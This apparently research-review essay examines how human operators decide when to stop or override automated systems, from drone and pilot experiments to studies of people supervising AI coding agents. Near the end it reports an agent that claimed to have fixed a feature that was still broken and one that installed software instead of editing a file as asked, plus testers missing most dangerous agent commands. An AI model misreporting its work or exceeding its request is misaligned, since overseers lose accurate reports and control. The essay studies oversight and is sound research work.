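A computer can also check for gradual faults after every round without showing every result to the operator. For example, it could raise an alarm when no more than 4 of the last 20 attempts succeeded. A given set of 20 attempts would trigger this alarm only 0.6% of the time if the machine still succeeds half the time, but 63% of the time if its success rate has fallen to 20%. The operator doesn't see the ordinary random variation, but can learn of a likely fault before the next scheduled report.

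An alarm that checks after every round has many opportunities to go off by chance, and operators who get too many false alarms will stop taking them seriously. When the alarm is silent, operators also can't tell whether the machine is working well or the alarm has failed. A regular signal that the alarm is working would help, and it would give operators no results to misread.

Alarms like these make fixed batches less attractive. Batches reduce the noise the operator sees but delay news of a fault, while a well-designed alarm can filter out most of the noise with less delay. Batches remain useful for information that people need to interpret themselves, such as the contractors' lists of unhappy customers.

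### Helping people without delaying their results

If operators fly too long because they misjudge the risk, helping them judge it may be better than changing when they see their results. Designers could set a stopping limit in advance, show the risk of a whole plan, let operators practise on simulated flights, or tell them whether each decision was sound.

A limit set in advance keeps an operator from being carried away by a good result, but the limit has to be sensible. The open-loop drone students set their own limits before the first flight and still planned too many rounds, so committing in advance was not enough on its own.

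A designer who knows the odds could program the drone to leave a junction once its image is worth 50. This rule earns almost as much as the best policy, and students could watch every picture without affecting it. Operators could still have a way to override the limit, which would be most useful when they know something the designer didn't foresee, such as that a particular junction matters more than the others. The limit would do little good if operators overrode it whenever things were going well.

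Students who thought only about the 2% risk of a single round might have chosen differently if the screen had shown their chance of bringing the drone home over all the rounds. The screen could also show how much they would lose in future earnings if the drone crashed.

The display should show only the risk of a crash in future rounds. The chance of a crash in a series of 50 rounds is 64%, but an operator who saw that figure after 50 safe rounds might commit the gambler's fallacy, thinking that a crash was due, and stop too early.

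People may understand a risk better if they see many simulated outcomes before making a real decision. *Debiasing Through Experience Sampling* (Hueber and Schwaiger, 2021) tested a training method of this kind, designed to reduce myopic loss aversion, with 894 students. A drone student could watch 100 simulated drones follow the same plan, which would require only time. With eight rounds at every junction, about 80 of them would crash. The student would see the crashes that are missing from the record of any drone still in the air.

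A computer could give feedback on the decision by reporting whether a round was worth flying, not only how it turned out. If a student at the first junction has an image worth 70 and sends the drone round again, the expected gain is 5 Taler and the expected loss is 11.8. The computer would therefore report an average loss of about 7 Taler, whether or not the image improved.

The strongest objection to intermittent feedback in tasks like the drone experiment is that when the odds are known, a computer can provide an assessment that luck doesn't affect. Results are delayed because they are noisy, but with this assessment there is nothing to average and so no reason to wait. It would be even more useful before the student decided than afterwards.

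The assessment can mislead people if the calculation behind it is wrong. A computer that used Protte and colleagues' one-step rule, for example, would have advised students to fly too far at the early junctions. An error like this affects everyone who trusts the system, whereas people misread their own results in different ways.

Protte and colleagues also proposed adapting feedback to how rationally each person behaves, which seems sensible because some of their students flew too far and others not far enough. But to detect that an operator stops too late, the system must already be able to determine when they should stop. Showing the operator that stopping point would be more direct than adjusting how often they see results.

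The case for intermittent feedback is stronger when nobody can calculate the right decision. For example, the operator may know how useful a picture is while the computer doesn't, or the failure rate may be unknown. The operator then has to learn from results, and the contractor experiment suggests that a detailed report on a longer period could help. However, that report would still show any streaks. Removing the order of the results would hide them, but the operator would lose details that might explain a change in performance.

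A modest change to the drone task would allow a direct test. Researchers could separately vary how often students see their results and how often they decide whether to stop, with each happening after either every round or every third round. Comparing the resulting four groups would separate the effect of seeing results less often from that of deciding less often. A fifth group could see every result along with the expected gain and loss of the next round. If that group made the best decisions, there would be little reason to withhold results from operators whose odds are known.

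## Evidence from pilots, robot operators and supervisors of AI agents

The drone students had one task, knew the odds and could take their time. Pilots, robot operators and programmers who supervise AI agents usually have training, but they have other work and can only estimate the odds that the next step will go wrong. Training may prevent some of the students' mistakes, but divided attention and unknown odds create others.

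### Pilots who fly on into bad weather

Pilots who aren't qualified to fly by instruments must turn back or land elsewhere when cloud or fog closes in. If they fly on, they have to keep deciding whether to continue or stop, and each further mile may be more dangerous than the last. *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather* (Wiegmann and Goh, 2000) reports that such flights caused only 2.5% of American general aviation accidents between 1990 and 1997, but 75% of those accidents were fatal, compared with 18% of the others.

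To find out why pilots continue flying into poor visibility, researchers had 32 pilots from a university training programme fly a simulated Cessna across Illinois. The pilots flew by hand, so this wasn't supervisory control, but the decision was similar. After about 45 minutes, visibility fell from 5 miles to 2, below the legal minimum. The pilots had five minutes to divert. Ten did, and 22 flew on.

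The two groups differed most clearly in how they judged the weather. When the researchers asked afterwards, the pilots who diverted estimated visibility correctly on average, while those who continued overestimated it by 1.4 miles. Their average estimate would therefore have been about 3.4 miles, above the usual American minimum of 3 miles, so many of them may have thought they were still within the rules. But they gave their estimates after deciding, and some may have remembered the weather as better than it was because they had flown on.

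The evidence for overconfidence is weaker. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant average, pilots who continued rated their skill and judgement at 4.64, compared with 4.25 for those who diverted. The difference was barely statistically significant. It also concerns overplacement, since the pilots compared themselves with other pilots. Nobody tested whether the more confident pilots were better, though the two groups had similar flying experience.

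Visibility estimates, self-rated skill and self-reported risk-taking together predicted 87% of the decisions, but predicting that everyone would continue would have been right 69% of the time. Wiegmann and Goh also chose these factors using the same pilots on whom they tested the prediction, so it would probably be less accurate with new pilots.

Commitment to the plan is harder to test in a simulator, because nobody is waiting at the destination. The pilots rated how much various personal and social motives had mattered, and the average ratings didn't differ significantly between those who continued and those who diverted. The largest gap was on the convenience of getting to their own car and going home, which the first group rated at 3.9 out of 7 and the second at 2.4. With a dozen motives on the list, one gap that large could easily be due to chance.

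Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare later tested commitment more directly, in *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions*, by varying when the bad weather arrived. Pilots who met it early flew further into it before diverting than those who met it late, and they were also more optimistic about the conditions. If pilots continued because of the time they had already invested, those who met the weather late should have flown further into it. The result favours misjudgement over commitment, although pilots may also have felt freer to take a longer look when they were still close to home. Commitment may matter in other situations, since pilots in a simulated low flight along a coast were more likely to continue if they had already come further.

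Pilots face a similar choice when deciding whether to land in fog. *Higher Landing Accuracy in Expert Pilots is Associated with Lower Activity*, a brain-imaging study, used a measure that helps to separate poor judgement from boldness. The measure compares how often a pilot lands when the runway is visible enough with how often they land when it isn't. Suppose one pilot lands in 90% of the safe cases and 40% of the unsafe ones, and another lands in 60% and 10%. Both score about 1.5, so they are equally good at telling the cases apart, but the first is much more willing to land. Better weather displays would help pilots with a low score, but might not restrain a bold pilot who already sees the conditions clearly.

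Pilots also have to decide whether to abandon an unstable approach, such as one that is too fast or too high. The weather experiments can't explain why some pilots continue, because pilots can read speed and height from the instruments and have less reason to misjudge them than the weather.

### Taking over too early

People who overrate their own ability instead of the machine's may take over when they should leave it alone, so overconfidence doesn't necessarily make people let it run for too long.

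In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. The robot mostly navigated on its own, but once in each tunnel it got stuck or took a bad route. Participants could step in once per tunnel by marking a destination for the robot on the map. The run then ended, and the researchers simulated what the robot would have done next.

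The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to solve its own problems. The robot explored more ground with help from the two more experienced groups than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel the robot did better alone than with human help. It made no serious mistake there until late in the run, and only a few people recognised and corrected it.

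The published statistics make these results look more certain than they are, because Jiang and colleagues treated the interventions as independent although each person contributed four. Allowing only one intervention also made waiting more valuable than it would normally be, because anyone who stepped in early couldn't help later.

Novices were about as confident in their interventions as experienced participants, with average ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10. Intermediate participants averaged only 4.2, although their interventions worked better than the novices'. Only 19 people gave ratings, but the pattern suggests that a little experience may make people more aware of how much they don't know. Each run ended at the intervention, so nobody saw whether their help had worked. Seeing the outcome might have corrected the novices' confidence.

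Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help when it needed it. They would then not have to recognise problems themselves, but this would work only if the robot could detect them, and it would not ask for help if it chose the wrong tunnel with high confidence.

An operator deciding whether to take over has to compare their own ability with the robot's. If a stuck robot has a 70% chance of freeing itself and the operator's help would succeed 60% of the time, the operator should wait. An operator who thinks their help would succeed 80% of the time will step in, and so will one who judges their own ability correctly but gives the robot only a 50% chance. An observer would see the same mistake in both cases, but the first operator needs a more accurate view of their own skill and the second needs a more accurate view of the robot's.

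Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, studied this comparison in a simulated pasteurisation plant that people could run automatically or by hand. Lee and his supervisor Neville Moray argued that people tend to use automatic control when they trust it more than they trust themselves. The drone students couldn't fly the drone by hand, so their long flights don't show whether confident operators would leave a real machine running or take over from it.

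### When there is little time to decide

Drivers of partly automated cars may have only seconds to decide whether to follow the car's advice. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, built a benchmark for such decisions. They asked 315 people how good or bad various outcomes would be when choosing a route, overtaking or avoiding a collision, and weighted the answers by how often the car's advice was right. They then compared the best possible choices with those that people made in two driving-simulator experiments, each with 54 participants.

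When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds, their choices came close to the benchmark. With less time, they tended to follow simple, cautious rules, such as always avoiding a possible collision regardless of the car's advice. The drone students made the opposite error, taking too much risk even without time pressure.

A simple rule, such as always braking, may still be a good one. Suppose braking gains 10 points if there is an obstacle and loses 2 if there isn't, while driving on loses 10 if there is an obstacle and gains 2 if there isn't. If the car reports a clear road and such reports are right 80% of the time, braking gains 0.4 points on average and driving on loses 0.4, so the driver should brake despite the report. If the reports are right 95% of the time, driving on is better by 2.8 points on average. Always braking is therefore a mistake only when the car is very reliable.

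The benchmark also takes its values from other people's questionnaire answers, so a driver who fears collisions more than the average respondent will seem to choose badly even if they consistently follow their own preferences.

### Trust after successes and failures

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, describe an early experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran the pasteurisation plant for 60 trials, including 10 for training, and rated their trust after each one. Trust rose slowly while a pump worked properly and fell sharply when Lee and Moray made it fail on trials 26 and 40.

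Yang and colleagues' own experiment had more frequent failures. Seventy-five people tried to recognise pictures they had seen before, with advice from a computer that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After each of 40 trials, they learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the computer. Again, failures lowered trust more than successes raised it.

A careful statistician would also change their estimate of a usually reliable machine more after a failure than after a success, although this can look like an overreaction to bad news. Suppose a machine has succeeded in 9 of 10 uses, and the operator takes 90% as its success rate. Another success raises the rate to 10 in 11, or 90.9%, while a failure lowers it to 9 in 11, or 81.8%. The failure should change the estimate nine times as much as the success.

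They also found that when the computer gave wrong advice, trust fell further if the person's final answer was also wrong. This is harder to justify, because the computer had made the same kind of error either way. People were judging it partly by the outcome. Supervisors who judge a machine this way will be too forgiving when they happen to catch its mistakes, and the machine may keep making them.

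The closest study to a streak experiment with an automated vehicle is *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021). In it, 42 students watched videos of a self-driving car dealing with hazards such as a broken-down truck. Half first saw the car succeed ten times in a row, and the other half saw it fail ten times in a row. Everyone then watched 20 more videos, in which the car failed one, four or six times. Each video paused before the outcome so that students could say whether they would take over.

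Students' reported trust adapted to the car's new performance within a few videos, but their choices changed less. Those who had seen ten successes were more likely to agree with the car in the later videos, and less likely to change their minds after seeing what it did. Ayoub and colleagues interpreted this as greater reliance on the car. This suggests that an early run of successes can influence people's decisions even after their reported trust has adjusted.

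However, this isn't evidence of the hot hand fallacy, because nobody told the students how often the car failed, so ten successes were a good reason to rely on it more. There was also no group without an early run, so the difference could come from successes making students bolder, failures making them more cautious, or both. All the failures happened in bad weather, which may have helped students predict them. A wrong choice about a video also had no consequences.

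To test for the hot hand fallacy, researchers would tell people the true failure rate and vary only the order of successes and failures. None of these pilot, robot or driving experiments did that. None varied how often people saw results either, so they can't settle whether intermittent feedback would help trained supervisors.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias and complacency can also make people let a machine continue when they should stop it. Mitchell and colleagues describe automation bias as accepting a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Complacency is a failure of attention, where people monitor a machine too loosely because it usually works. The hot hand fallacy, by contrast, is a mistaken inference from a sequence of results.

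Suppose a drone's computer recommends another pass although the battery is nearly empty. Three operators might follow the recommendation for different reasons. The first sees the battery level but follows the computer anyway, which is automation bias. The second no longer looks at the battery because the last 50 flights went well, which is complacency. The third knows that results are independent but feels that three good pictures make a fourth more likely, which is the hot hand fallacy.

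They would need different help. The first operator might do better by deciding before seeing the computer's decision, and the second might need an alarm. Showing the third operator the true chance of success might correct their belief about the odds, which neither of the other measures would do.

A run of successes can make people complacent even if they draw no false conclusion from it. An operator may correctly believe that every run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure and still stop checking, because checking is dull and almost never finds anything. Whether stopping is a mistake depends on the stakes. If a failure would cost $10,000 and a check would always prevent it, each check is worth $10 on average, which easily justifies a few seconds' attention.

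The drone students could hardly have shown either problem, because the computer gave them no recommendations and they had no warning signs to overlook. Both problems are serious possibilities for people who supervise AI agents.

### How people supervise AI agents

The best behavioural evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They also don't approve everything out of habit, since they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

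In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command that wouldn't actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline looks like complacency, but testers may instead have been tired, or may have concluded from the many safe requests that the next one would be safe too. If Anthropic didn't assign the position of the dangerous command at random, people who approved requests quickly may also have been more likely to reach the 50th request. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users.

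The comparison between the testers and the automatic check leaves out how often each wrongly blocked a safe command. A check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but make the agent useless. Still, the automatic check caught six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, which is a strong argument against relying on people to approve each step, at least in the way these testers did.

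Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of usage data, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

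These users seem to move from approving each step ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed ("on the loop"). Their higher interruption rate suggests that they still pay attention. But new users who approve every step have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad one. The data also provide little information about people who had bad experiences and stopped using the agent before they reached 750 sessions.

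People may be justified in giving an agent more freedom if it has become more reliable. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions alone are therefore not evidence of complacency, and researchers also need to know how many serious mistakes people missed.

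*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who supervised AI agents. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success in finding defects varied widely. They ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but often in ways that could not have revealed the defect, so counting their checks would have made them seem diligent. The study is closer to direct evidence of overconfidence than the drone flights are, because it measured both confidence and success.

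People do notice some problems in real sessions. *SWE-chat* (2026) describes one in which a user asked an agent to edit a text file, and it began installing software instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. In another session, the agent reported that it had fixed a feature, and the user sent a screenshot showing that it was still broken. Both mistakes were easier to notice than a dangerous command among dozens of routine ones.

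### What developers say they do

Surveys and interviews cover habits that usage data miss, but they depend on people describing their own behaviour accurately. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers who use AI agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An action such as deleting a file or reading a password may leave no trace in the code, so a careful code review can miss it.

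In the survey, developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Knowing about a risk evidently isn't enough to make people check for it. But the survey can't show that awareness makes people careless, because heavy users of agents may both hear about more incidents and have more requests to approve.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of survey respondents said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step, and people tended to supervise the agent less closely as their confidence in it grew. One participant thought following the agent too closely defeated the purpose of using it. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also did little monitoring while the agent worked. They relied more on setting limits beforehand and reviewing the results afterwards, so they were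 closer to an open loop than the term "human in the loop" suggests.

When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers mentioned agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. Reversibility would change the decision to continue or stop, because an operator who could undo a drone's crash would have little reason to stop early. The answers are only preferences, though, and don't show that people would supervise such agents well.

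None of this work on AI agents tested whether a streak of good results makes people approve a bad action, or whether they supervise better when they see results less often. A test of either question could use measures from *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), such as how often people intervene, when in the task they intervene, and whether they then hand control back to the agent.

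### When recent errors predict the next one

A supervisor who knows an AI agent's overall error rate may still be right to react to its recent results. An agent that misreads a file may base its next steps on the mistake, so errors can come in clusters. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's earlier errors help predict later ones. In two collections of agent records, forecasts that used the history of errors did better than those that didn't.

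The improvement was small in the larger collection, which contained 270 failures in about 9,000 decisions. Using the history raised the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome by about 0.4% on average. Even so, while a useless picture is no reason to stop the drone, an error by such an agent is some reason to look more closely at its next step.

Yan and colleagues also modelled when a person should take control, how much they should check and when they should hand control back. In computer simulations, a policy that took account of recent errors did better than leaving either the human or the agent in charge throughout. No people took part in these simulations, and Yan and colleagues assumed that the supervisor notices errors promptly. Anthropic's testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands that were in plain view, so a real supervisor might notice no errors and hand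 over control while the agent's errors were accumulating.
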